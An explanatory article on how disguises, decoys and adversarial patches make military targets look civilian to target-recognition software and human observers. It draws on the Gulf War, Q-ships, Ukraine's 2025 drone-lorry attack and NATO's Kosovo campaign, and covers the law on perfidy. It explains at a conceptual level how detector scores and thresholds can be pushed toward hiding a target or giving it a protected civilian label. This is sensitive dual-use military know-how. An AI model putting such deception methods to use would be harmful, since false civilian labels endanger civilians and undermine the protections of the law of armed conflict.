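# Decoys, camouflage and adversarial patches that make military targets appear civilian

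## How a targeting system sorts military from civilian objects

Armies protect their equipment partly by deceiving whoever is searching for it. A disguise makes real military equipment look like a civilian object, such as a missile launcher hidden under the bodywork of a delivery lorry. A decoy is a dummy, such as a plywood tank, that its builders want the enemy to mistake for the real thing. For most of their history, these tricks had to fool only human observers. Software now does part of the searching, and some deceivers have begun trying to fool it. Their best-known tool is the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed in advance to make an image-recognition model err when the pattern appears on or near an object.

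The software is called automatic target recognition. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter, defines it narrowly as the unaided processing of sensor data to locate and classify targets, though in practice most such systems assist a human operator. The steps between the sensor and the decision to fire determine what a deception has to achieve. To illustrate them, suppose a military supply truck is parked at the edge of a village as an enemy drone passes overhead.

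### From the sensor to the decision

The drone's camera turns the scene into a grid of pixels. From high up, the truck may measure only twenty or thirty pixels across, and that alone can keep it from being detected. A detector is a model that locates objects in an image and gives each a label and a score. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of freely available detector on 3,316 frames of people, cars and armoured vehicles. On objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, filmed from the air, no model got above 10% average precision, a measure that combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its reports are right. On large objects, the same models all reached at least 41% before any extra training. Other sensors record heat or radar echoes instead of light, but the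 later steps are much the same.

The detector then draws boxes around possible objects. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) describes one such detector, YOLOv3, which gives each box a position and size, an "objectness" score for the probability that it contains any object, and a probability for the object's class. The traditional design has two stages. The first marks whatever stands out from its surroundings, and the second uses a classifier, a model that assigns one label to an object or image, to discard the clutter and label the rest. If the first stage draws no box around the truck, the classifier never receives an image of it.

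If the system has drawn a box around an object, the classifier gives each label on its list a confidence score, and the scores add up to 1. If the highest score is below a set threshold, the system neither reports that label nor acts on it.

Whether forces may attack a labelled object also depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against what they may use weapons. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an invented scenario in which software recognises an enemy armoured vehicle and tracks it until it stops beside a school. The school's presence means the vehicle is no longer an eligible target, although its label is still correct. Other rules depend on the label itself. "Civilian vehicle" and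 "ambulance" are protected categories, so the system or its operator must not attack objects with those labels.

These categories come from the law of armed conflict, which defines a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective. An attacker who is in doubt about a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, must treat it as civilian, according to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Whether an object is a military objective depends on its "nature, location, purpose or use", in the wording that the judges in the Galić case adopted in 2003, reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, a legal information service. A camera records at best the first two. A civilian lorry full of shells can be a military objective because of its use, but from above it looks like any other lorry.

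The Congressional Research Service (2026) distinguishes three arrangements in US policy for who acts on the system's label. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the operator watches and can halt the weapon. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. The boundaries between these arrangements are not sharp. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that a "specific target group" could in theory be a formation that a drone's own computer vision picks out, which would leave much of the sorting to software even in a weapon classed as semi-autonomous. The same type of recognition software can advise a person or steer a weapon, according to the ICRC's *Artificial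 intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, so the software alone does not reveal which arrangement is in use.

In October 2019, during a US raid on the Islamic State leader's compound in Syria, recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from work. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. When a commander has less time to check a detection, the outcome depends more on what the software reported.

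### Training data and the list of labels

A classifier learns from a large set of images in which people have marked and named the objects. Training adjusts the model until its output matches those names. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes US military software that learned from thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. Few developers have comparable data. Liezenga and colleagues had to rely on models trained mostly on everyday civilian photographs, which sometimes left the gun barrel out of the boxes they drew around armoured vehicles. To compare the models, they had to merge tanks, army trucks, cars and buses into the single label "vehicle". They acknowledge that a human operator must then judge whether a detected vehicle is a threat. Because such a detector gives military and civilian vehicles the same label, making a military truck look civilian helps only if it deceives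 the operator.

A classifier can also learn unintended cues from its training images, such as the ground around a vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) examined classifiers for synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. On a standard set of ten military vehicle types, a modern network identified the right type 99.1% of the time. When Shaya blanked out the central square that held the vehicle, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, the network still scored 73.3%, where guessing would give 10%. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, accuracy was 96.8% in the scenes that the network had trained on and 22.8% in new ones. These figures do not carry over directly to our truck, because telling one vehicle type from another requires finer distinctions than telling military from civilian. They do suggest that a change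 of scenery can greatly lower a target's score, even without camouflage.

Designers fix the list of labels before the system goes into use. According to the textbook chapter, the labels are mutually exclusive but do not cover everything in the world, and designers can add an "other" label for the rest. Without that label, the system still scores an unfamiliar object under the existing ones. Engineers call an object out of distribution when it is unlike anything in the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes the risk that a model will assign such an object to a known category. It also describes a common remedy, which is to reject any object whose scores are all low.

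The white paper by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB gives an example in which referring uncertain cases to a person works. A ship classifier that had probably not been trained on whaling ships scored one at 28% for "training ship", which counts as roughly civilian, and 20% for "patrol boat". The rigging pushed the result towards the civilian label and the harpoon towards the military one. Because both scores are so low, the decision passes to an officer, who can recognise the harpoon.

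However, unfamiliar objects do not always score low. When Shaya withheld the reference images of a few vehicle types at one viewing angle but kept those of the others, accuracy on those few types fell to 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had references at that angle. Most images of the few types were misidentified as types that still had references at that angle. A gap in the reference library therefore tends to produce a wrong identification, and the same is likely for a disguised vehicle unless the library includes images of disguised vehicles.

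### Missed targets, false alarms and the threshold

A missed target is a real target that the system fails to report, and a false alarm is a report where there is no real target. Neither rate means much without the other, because a system that reported a target at every pixel would find 100% of targets, as the textbook chapter observes, but would be useless. Raising the threshold for reporting a target reduces false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

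False alarms are hard to define when a system has to sort military objects from civilian ones. If military trucks are on the target list and the system reports the equivalent civilian truck, the textbook chapter leaves each project to decide whether that is an error. The chapter also mentions a "don't care" class, whose members don't affect a system's test score. If engineers put civilian trucks in that class, they never measure how often their system confuses them with military trucks.

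Suppose the classifier scores our truck as 0.55 military truck, 0.30 civilian truck and 0.15 background. With a threshold of 0.5 the system reports a military truck, but with a threshold of 0.8 it reports nothing. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar case in road traffic: the detector YOLOv5 missed a group of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.8 and found them at 0.5. The study also records a non-existent pedestrian with a score of 0.89, so even a high threshold did not exclude every false detection.

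Engineers usually set a detector's threshold using images that resemble its training data, so the threshold may not suit conditions in the field. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of detectors with thresholds set this way and finds no guarantee that the share of missed objects will stay within a given limit once conditions change. In one of the studies, a detector trained on one collection of street scenes and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects.

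A stricter threshold also makes a detector easier to deceive. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured how often adversarial patterns defeated detectors on images of people. Against YOLO11s, they succeeded in 67.2% of cases at a threshold of 0.1, 78.3% at 0.5 and 83.8% at 0.7. The other five detectors showed the same trend.

### Three ways a real target escapes

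A truck can go unreported because the detector never finds it. Trees or a net may cover it, it may be too small in the image, or a pattern on its roof may push the objectness score towards zero. The detector may also find the truck but score the correct label too low. Both cases look identical on the operator's screen, and both count as hiding, which is deception that leaves the model reporting no object. The opponent can recover a truck with a weak label score by lowering the threshold, which also produces more false alarms, but no classifier setting will recover a truck that never got a box.

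In the remaining case, called a class change, the system reports the truck but under a wrong label that the deceiver chose, here a protected civilian one. More invented scores show the difference.

| State of the truck | Military truck | Civilian truck | Background | Report at threshold 0.5 | Report at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Military truck | None |
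| Weakened score | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | None | None |
| Modest class change | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | Civilian truck | None |
| Strong class change | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Civilian truck | Civilian truck |

To hide the truck from a system with a threshold of 0.5, the deceiver has to lower the "military truck" score by a little more than 0.05, and it does not matter which other label gains. To have the truck reported as civilian, he has to raise the score of one particular civilian label by at least 0.20. At a threshold of 0.8, the truck is hidden without any change, but the civilian label has to gain at least 0.50. To pass as civilian, the truck also has to remain detectable, because a pattern that stops the system from drawing a box around it removes the civilian label too. The label then has to hold while the drone circles and the light changes, and the truck has to look civilian to any person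 who views the image.

The scores are only a rough guide to effort, and the ranking depends on the threshold. A system with no threshold, which always reported the highest-scoring label, would confuse the two similar truck labels more easily than it would mistake the truck for background. It would call the truck civilian after a shift of just over 0.125 from one truck label to the other, but would need a shift of more than 0.20 to call it background.

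Changing the class a system assigns to a target is worth the extra effort when the opponent would call off an attack because of a protected label. Hiding works just as well against a weapon that searches only for listed types of military vehicle, since it passes over a civilian truck and an empty field alike. But a hidden truck may be detected in the next frame, by another sensor or by the operator's naked eye, and nothing then protects it. A truck that the system has reported as civilian has already been found and cleared, so the rules of engagement help protect it.

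Some proposals would give civilian labels more weight. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, the American research organisation CNA suggests software that monitors the area around a target and alerts the attacking force when more people appear there. Such alerts can save lives when the recognition is right, but they also make a false civilian label more useful to anyone who can produce one.

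### Decoys and the other kinds of deception

A decoy is meant to make the system report a target where there is none, so that the opponent wastes ammunition and time on it. Its builders want a false alarm, so unlike the truck driver, they benefit from a low threshold. If a crude dummy scores 0.60 for "military truck", a threshold of 0.5 accepts it and one of 0.8 rejects it, but the higher threshold also rejects the real truck, which scores 0.55. Raising the threshold to reject decoys therefore makes hiding easier, and lowering it to find hidden trucks makes the system report more decoys.

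Van Lier and colleagues list the errors an attacker can try to cause in a detector: missing an object, detecting one that isn't there, getting its position wrong or giving it the wrong label. Position errors do little to help military equipment pass as civilian. The table below relates the other three to the main kinds of deception. One of these is the false signature, a misleading version of what an object emits or reflects in one part of the spectrum, such as heat or radar.

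| Deception | What it acts on | Error it seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise: real equipment with a civilian appearance | The object's visible shape and colour, and so both the classifier and the human observer | Class change from military to civilian |
| Decoy: a dummy with a military appearance | The detector, the classifier and the human observer | False alarm |
| Pattern: an adversarial patch, or adversarial camouflage over much of the surface | The model's internal scores, often with no attempt to fool a person | Hiding, or class change if the pattern is computed for a chosen label |
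| False signature: added, altered or suppressed heat or radar returns | Sensors other than the ordinary camera | False alarm when it supports a decoy; hiding or class change when it covers real equipment |

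## Disguising military equipment as civilian objects

A disguise copies the features by which an observer recognises a civilian object. For a delivery lorry, these include its shape (a closed box with no gun or missile rail), colour, and markings, such as a company name and a number plate. Setting and movement matter too, because most lorries drive in ordinary traffic and stop where other lorries stop.

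A disguise needs to copy only what the observer can perceive. If a drone's camera shows a supply truck as twenty or thirty pixels, the truck's outline, colour and surroundings are visible, but a company name on the door is not. A police officer at a checkpoint can read the name and ask for the papers. A wide-area radar records less detail than either. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, written after the 1999 war over Kosovo, describes wide-area radars that could detect moving vehicles but could barely distinguish military from civilian ones. Against such a radar, a military truck driving along a road needed little further disguise. Sharper cameras could tell a tank from a truck but covered only a narrow area.

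Software may rely on features that a human observer would ignore. Shaya's radar networks identified many vehicles from the surrounding ground alone, so repainting a truck may not disguise it from such software if it is parked beside a trench. Most disguises described below were meant to fool bomber crews, submarine captains, pilots and customs officers rather than software.

### Factories under false suburbs

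After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, aircraft makers on the US west coast feared air raids. In 1942, a Japanese submarine shelled Fort Stevens, at the mouth of the Columbia River (Cascade PBS, 2024). Lockheed in Burbank, California, and Boeing in Seattle covered their plants with imitation suburbs. Boeing's *Camouflaged Plant II* describes a 26-acre village on the factory roof, with cottages of painted canvas, lawns of green burlap, and trees of wire mesh and wood covered in chicken feathers. The village took a million board feet of lumber and one and a half million square feet of chicken wire.

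The designers copied what a bomber crew would see. Most of the Seattle houses were only a few feet tall because they only had to look real from above, according to Jalopnik's *Boeing Hid This Entire Factory With A Fake Neighborhood*. The false suburbs also needed movement, since one that never changed would look odd in photographs taken on different days. At Burbank, people moved rubber cars around from time to time, California Sun reports. Workers on their breaks took in laundry from the false gardens, according to Lockheed Martin's *Lockheed During World War II*.

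There is little evidence of how well the disguises worked. Lockheed Martin says that John Ohmer, who led the work, took a War Department general up to 5,000 feet and asked him to find the plant, but the general could see only suburbs. This is the company's own account of one friendly observer at one height. The disguises also had visible faults. EAA Warbirds of America, a vintage military aircraft association, points out rips in the netting over the Douglas plant in Santa Monica, which look like potholes from the air. The design podcast 99% Invisible says the Seattle village looked somewhat out of place among its industrial surroundings. Enemy bombers never came, so nobody knows whether a crew with a map and a few seconds to aim would have noticed. Many local people knew about the plants, but this would have mattered only if one of them had told the enemy.

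### Iraqi missile launchers in 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain from mobile launchers, and the US-led coalition sent aircraft to hunt for them. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a 2001 RAND study, describes two types of launcher. One was an eight-wheeled Soviet military vehicle. The other, the Al Waleed, looked like a civilian lorry largely because it was a modified one, a Saab-Scania tractor-trailer. The Iraqis also disguised missile supply vehicles as civilian buses and hid launchers in culverts and under highway bridges. They used decoys as well, and UN inspectors could not tell the best of these from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards.

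Aircrews worked mostly at night with infrared and radar sensors, on which the launchers looked almost the same as ordinary trucks. The RAND study reports that in 42 sightings during the war, aircrews located the launcher well enough to release weapons only eight times.

Aircrews nevertheless reported many successes. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's study of the campaign, examined about 100 reported strikes on mobile launchers. It concluded that most and possibly all involved decoys, other vehicles or objects with a similar signature, according to the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*. UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, and many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles.

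These findings do not isolate the effect of disguise, because decoys, hiding places, darkness and poor sensors also protected the launchers. In a US trial shortly before the war, aircrews who had the exact coordinates of a real Scud launcher still found it nearly impossible to locate at night. The findings do show that the resemblance can endanger civilians. When launchers look like fuel trucks, an attacker who is determined to hit launchers will also hit fuel trucks. On 30 January 1991, US Central Command showed reporters a film of vehicles that it identified as mobile launchers, but they were far more likely to have been commercial fuel trucks.

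### Hidden weapons on merchant ships

In the First World War, Britain used Q-ships, merchant ships with concealed guns, to lure German submarines within range. The submarines carried few torpedoes, so their captains often surfaced to sink small steamers by gunfire. When a submarine appeared, some of the Q-ship's crew rowed away in lifeboats as if abandoning ship, while the gunners stayed hidden. Once the submarine came close, the gunners dropped their screens, raised the British naval flag and opened fire. Historians credit Q-ships with sinking about a dozen of the roughly 180 submarines that Germany lost. Submarine captains who had learned to distrust lone steamers could torpedo them from under water instead, which also endangered genuine merchant crews.

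Missile launchers built into shipping containers apply the same idea at much longer range. Clarke, in *The Club-K Anti-Ship Missile System*, describes a Russian launcher that sits in a standard container on a cargo ship's deck and stays hidden until the roof opens and the missile rises. Because the container has a civilian shape, colour and markings, an overhead camera can detect almost nothing that distinguishes it from the hundreds of similar containers around it. Tremmel (2026), in *Containing the Threat of Containerized Missiles*, expects American commanders to face such launchers in any war over Taiwan.

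A Chinese container ship photographed in Shanghai in December 2025 was much easier to recognise. Naval News' *Container Ship Turned Missile Battery Spotted in China* counted at least 48 launch cells in containers on its deck, along with radars and a close-range defensive gun, and confirmed the ship's location from satellite images. By early January, a truck-mounted catapult for launching drones had replaced most of the cells, according to The Maritime Executive (2026). Sutton's *Chinese Q Ship* treats the vessel as a demonstration and highlights its radars, which are of the standard found on modern frigates. These radars let the ship fight on its own, but they also spoil its disguise because ordinary cargo ships don't carry them. Public knowledge of container launchers comes largely from tests, exhibitions and photographs like these, which do not show how well the launchers would evade an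 enemy looking for them.

### The trucks of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones launched from lorries. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, agents smuggled the drones into Russia, hid them in wooden cabins and loaded the cabins onto ordinary cargo lorries. Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, parked at set times at fuel stations and roadside stops near the bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, and after the drones took off, the lorries blew up. The flight was so short that the drones reached the aircraft before the air defences could react.

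The lorries, drivers and roads were genuine, so only the cargo had to be disguised. The SBU called the cabins "hunting lodges", and Russian customs officers saw camping gear, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). The drones lay under a false top, and finding them would have taken careful measurement or even an X-ray, according to Lawfare. RBC-Ukraine, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the cargo crossed the border through corrupt Russian customs.

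The plan nearly failed in transit when one driver discovered the drones, apparently because a cabin's roof had come off. According to United24 Media, the SBU told him that they were for monitoring wildlife and catching poachers, and a bonus helped convince him. The disguise lasted at all four bases until the roofs opened. The estimate of 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed comes from the SBU, which carried out the operation, and reflects the whole operation rather than the disguise alone.

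### Where a disguise breaks

Paint and plywood change how a vehicle looks, but not its weight or the heat it gives off. A launcher carrying a missile is much heavier than an empty bus, so it leaves deeper ruts in soft ground, and a weighbridge would expose it. Heat can also reveal a disguised vehicle. If a parked delivery lorry has a generator running inside, its cargo box stays warm when it should be cold. The SBU's cabins had solar panels and batteries to power the drones, so the agents did not need a generator.

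A disguised vehicle can also be identified by its route and the vehicles travelling with it. Missile launchers need fuel, supplies and guards, so disguising the launcher achieves little if an obvious military convoy follows it. Iraq's false buses dealt with part of that problem, but several buses leaving a barracks together and turning off into empty desert would still look suspicious. An analyst watching hours of footage can notice this movement even if every frame shows a convincing bus, whereas software that labels each frame separately cannot.

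A military aircraft can look civilian while its radio signals identify it as military. In September 2025 the US military killed 11 people in an attack on a boat that it said was smuggling drugs. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues report in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that the aircraft had no military markings and carried its weapons inside the fuselage. However, its transponder was broadcasting a military tail number. The people on the boat probably had no equipment to receive that signal. They turned back towards Venezuela, apparently after seeing the plane, so its civilian appearance may not have reassured them.

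Firing ends the disguise, at least for a while. The roof has to open or the missile has to stand upright, and at night the flame of a large missile is visible from far away. After that the crew depend on speed. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but the Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a Pentagon finding that a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes of firing. An aircraft that arrived at that moment would have to search a circle with a radius of five miles, or about 79 square miles. The area grows with the square of the time, so after twenty minutes at the same speed it would be about 314 square miles. By then the disguise is useful again because the launcher is one truck among many.

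### When the civilian label is correct

The SBU's lorries were civilian trucks, so a recognition system that labelled them "civilian truck" would have been right. They became military objectives only through their use, as a civilian lorry full of shells would. The law largely tolerates such use, according to the Lieber Institute's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025). Better training images would not help the system detect such use, because its label is already correct.

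When a military vehicle looks civilian, evidence of its use has to come from another source, such as an X-ray, an informant or long observation. Disguised vehicles are rare, so even an accurate inspection can flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose that 100,000 lorries pass a checkpoint and five of them carry drones. An inspection that catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will also stop about 1,000 innocent lorries, so only about one flagged lorry in 200 will contain drones. Guards at a checkpoint can unload the flagged lorries to check them, but an armed drone overhead can't inspect their cargo.

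### What the law allows

The law of armed conflict permits most deception, and camouflage and decoys are lawful ruses of war. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intent to betray that belief, and feigning civilian status is one form of it. A launcher disguised as a bus to avoid attack is therefore a different case from one that fires on soldiers while disguised. In *The Law and Containerized Missile and Rocket Launch Systems*, Pedrozo (2025) writes that posing as a merchant ship and then firing a Club-K missile at the enemy would probably be perfidy. The dispute over the American aircraft is about intent. A retired Air Force lawyer told Savage and colleagues that the attack was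 a war crime if the paint had tricked the people on the boat into not fleeing or surrendering. *Perfidious planes?* (2026), a post on the Duke University blog Lawfire, replies that a civilian appearance does not establish perfidy without a specific intent to betray, and that the military transponder signal is evidence against such intent.

Lawyers also disagree about whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, prefers to read Article 37 as referring to a human adversary, because a machine only executes its programming. In his view, the case for perfidy is stronger if a false label leads a human operator to cancel a strike. He adds that intent to abuse the law is easier to establish when someone knowingly makes a system output a protected label than when the system overlooks the target. On that reasoning, getting a target labelled "civilian"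 carries more legal risk than hiding it. But the deceiver usually cannot see the enemy's screen, as Kwik points out in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), and may know that the pattern works without knowing which label it produces.

Kwik, Samuel White and Dora Velenczei have since argued for a broader reading in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2026). They propose that a system relies on a signal, in the legal sense, whenever it holds back an attack because of that signal. On this reading, deliberately triggering that restraint and then exploiting it to harm people would already be perfidy under Article 37. They warn that otherwise the armies whose software most reliably respected protected categories would be the easiest to deceive, and would have a reason to make the software ignore them.

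## Serbian decoys and civilian vehicles in Kosovo, 1999

In spring 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop violence by Yugoslav forces against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. The Yugoslav army, which many accounts call Serbian, set out dummy tanks and guns as targets for NATO pilots. Some of its troops also travelled in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules forbade the pilots to attack. NATO used the same aircraft, sensors and rules against both kinds of deception, and its investigators could visit the bombed sites after the war.

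### What the pilots could see

NATO had publicly ruled out a ground invasion, so Yugoslav commanders did not need to mass their tanks to block one. Units scattered, hid in woods, barns and villages, and moved mostly at night or under cloud. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001) quotes British pilots who saw nothing move in daylight and on some days could not find a single tank. US defence secretary Cohen and Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Shelton (2000) told Congress that the weather allowed unimpeded air strikes on only 24 of the campaign's 78 days.

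Anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles kept most aircraft high. Lambeth gives the usual minimum as 15,000 feet, although from mid-April the pilots who found targets and directed strikes could descend to 5,000 feet to identify a possible target. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, describes doing this job in an A-10 attack aircraft. He flew above 10,000 feet and searched by eye, using commercially available image-stabilized binoculars that magnified 20 times. His aircraft had no satellite navigation and no targeting pod, the camera unit he later used in Afghanistan.

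Other sensors varied in how well they helped Haun identify vehicles. On 8 April a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles, but when Haun flew over it he saw a column of refugees. A Predator drone's camera then showed two armoured personnel carriers and a supposed tank, which Haun identified as a self-propelled gun and destroyed with a missile. The drone flew lower and slower than any crewed aircraft, so its camera could identify vehicles, but commanders often used it for other tasks.

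*Kosovo and the Current Myth of Information Superiority* (Thomas, 2000) reports that pilots could fire only at targets they had recognised visually. It quotes the director of DARPA, the US military's research agency, who said a human had to look at each target because "we don't trust our identification systems".

### Dummies that absorbed bombs

Most of the dummies were cheap. Lambeth describes tanks made of milk-carton material, and wood-burning stoves with chimneys tilted to look like gun barrels. Some decoys contained water, which warmed in the sun and imitated the heat of a vehicle or a gun barrel. Thomas mentions an old tractor with a telephone pole attached, which looked like a tank from 15,000 feet. Other false targets were real equipment of little value. Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* (1999) reports that some of the bombed tanks and vehicles were obsolete and some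 had been sitting on blocks.

The army also exploited the delay between a reconnaissance photograph and an attack. Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, quotes a Yugoslav official as saying that missile crews fired and then replaced their launchers with mock-ups. NATO needed at least 12 hours to find the site and return to bomb it, so the crews knew how long they had to move. Thomas describes a variation in which the army let satellites and reconnaissance flights see real vehicles and then swapped them for dummies, so an analyst could correctly identify a tank in a photograph and the bomb would still hit a dummy.

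At one bridge, a polyethylene imitation stood 300 yards upstream of the real one. The headline of Evans's (1999) report in The Times also mentioned dummy roads and soldiers. According to Fisk's source, technicians took apart an unexploded Tomahawk cruise missile and concluded that it partly homed in on heat. Reservists then burned tyres beside bridges and painted the road surfaces in several colours, because each colour gives off a different amount of heat. However, Cohen and Shelton list the Tomahawk's guidance as satellite navigation, so the fires and paint may have been meant to fool a heat sensor that the missile did not have. NATO destroyed or badly damaged 45 road and rail bridges.

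Pilots often struck whatever they found without trying to distinguish dummies from real vehicles. Haun explains that a target that disappeared when the bomb hit had probably been a decoy. General John Jumper, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, said that his forces had "plenty of bombs for decoys" and that circling to check would have exposed crews to enemy fire. Haun likewise argues that when targets are rare and bombs plentiful, wasting some bombs is better than letting a real tank escape. The calculation changes when precision weapons are scarce. Thomas reports that US and NATO stocks ran very low early in the war, and Haun expects decoys to matter more to air forces that depend on a limited number of expensive weapons.

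### Civilian vehicles that prevented attack

Haun watched Serbian troops take civilian vehicles and drive them from village to village to expel the ethnic Albanian inhabitants. The troops did not have to build or paint anything, because the vehicles were genuine. Haun knew who was inside, but the vehicles still protected the troops because the rules of engagement put civilian vehicles off limits.

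Cohen and Shelton also report that Yugoslav forces dispersed among civilian traffic. On roads full of refugees, a pilot who had not seen troops get into a car had little chance of identifying it from above.

Civilian cars mattered more than dummies to what happened on the ground, because they kept the soldiers inside from being targeted at all. A dummy used up a NATO bomb and some time, and may have spared a real tank nearby, but a few soldiers with rifles could empty a village without a tank. General Joseph Ralston, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the tank "an irrelevant item in the context of ethnic cleansing" (quoted in Lambeth). *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002) concludes that the air campaign had little direct effect on the violence against civilians, which NATO had set out to stop.

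### Civilians mistaken for soldiers

On 14 April, near the town of Djakovica, American F-16s bombed a convoy that included refugees. According to Lambeth, the pilot directing the strike had seen evenly spaced vehicles of uniform size and colour, whose occupants seemed to be burning houses. An airborne command post, supported by a drone, confirmed the convoy as a valid military target. During the attack, someone reported that some of the vehicles might be civilian tractors, and the pilot directing the strike called off the other aircraft. A-10 pilots then examined the convoy through binoculars and saw military vehicles and others, in several colours, that might have been civilian.

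Nardulli and colleagues, drawing on a Human Rights Watch investigation, put the number of civilians killed at 73. NATO conceded only that it might have hit civilian vehicles. Some details remain in dispute, including whether Serbian forces had placed civilians in the convoy as shields. The pilot was misled mostly by features of the convoy as a whole, such as its even spacing, and refugees driving in a line can look much the same.

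After the attack, NATO tightened its rules. Unless a target was clearly military, such as a tank in the open, pilots needed clearance from the operations centre in Italy. The air commander there often made the decision after checking other sources, such as drone video, and aircraft sometimes ran low on fuel while they waited. Lambeth judges that these restrictions hampered attacks far more than the minimum altitude did. The restrictions also made civilian vehicles safer for the troops who travelled in them.

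Haun made a different kind of mistake on 12 May, when he attacked a long metal building near the village of Viti. Intelligence had reported tanks in the village. Empty earth banks like those the army built to shelter tanks stood beside the building, and heavy vehicle tracks led from them to it. He got permission to attack, and his bombs and those of two Turkish F-16s set the building on fire. When he visited in 2010, the family who owned it told him that the army had kept tanks there but had left the day before the attack. The bombs had killed 60 sheep and destroyed a tractor and a car, but the couple in the attached house escaped. Haun had identified the target from its surroundings, much as Shaya's radar networks could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it.

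### Human observers and recognition software

The war provides no measurement of how well a dummy tank deceives a detector. Thomas writes that the Serbs fooled both "human and software interpreters", but his examples concern people misreading what they saw. A model working from only a few pixels might mistake a tractor and pole for a tank, as pilots did. It might also reject a dummy that fooled a person, if it had learned to rely on a detail the builders left out.

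The vehicles swapped for dummies are more informative because the deception did not depend on a poor view. Even if software correctly labels a tank in a morning photograph, a dummy may have replaced the tank by evening. Better recognition would help only if the system analyzed a new image shortly before the bomb fell.

Civilian cars would probably work just as well against software, because it would be correct to label them civilian, as it was for the Ukrainian lorries of 2025. Commanders could use software that tracked a car from the moment armed men got in to learn what Haun already knew, but he still could not attack. Only changing the rules would have removed the cars' protection, and that would have put every refugee's car at greater risk.

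NATO's practice resembled a detector whose threshold varied by location. Pilots attacked tank shapes in open fields on weak evidence, and so wasted bombs on decoys made from cartons and stoves. They required strong evidence before attacking vehicles in traffic, which meant that soldiers in cars could escape attack. This stricter standard still failed at Djakovica, where several observers accepted the same misleading features.

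### Counting the damage

On 10 June, as the bombing ended, the Pentagon announced large Yugoslav losses. General Nebojsa Pavkovic, who commanded the Yugoslav Third Army in Kosovo, gave much smaller numbers on 16 June. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) lists most of the rival figures side by side. The dispute revived in May 2000, when Newsweek published numbers from a leaked draft report. Its article, *Kosovo Cover Up* (reposted 2015), says that the US Air Force had suppressed the report.

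| Date | Who gave the figures | Method | Tanks | Armoured carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 1999 | Pentagon | Damage assessments made during the war | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| 16 June 1999 | Pavkovic, for the Yugoslav army | His own statement, with no published method | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| 24 June 1999 | Evans, in The Times | Apparently Pavkovic's figure | 13 | Not given | Not given |
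| 3 August 1999 | Draft by NATO's survey team, reported by Newsweek in May 2000 | Wrecks still on the ground in July | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 16 September 1999 | NATO | Pilots' reports supported by at least one other source | 93 | 153 | 389 |

The tank figures of 13, 13 and 14 are not three independent counts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) traces the number in The Times to Pavkovic, who also said that his side had shot down 47 NATO aircraft, when NATO had lost two. Fisk reports that Pavkovic gave another figure, of seven tanks lost. Evans did add one independent observation, that peacekeepers searching Kosovo had so far found only three crippled tanks.

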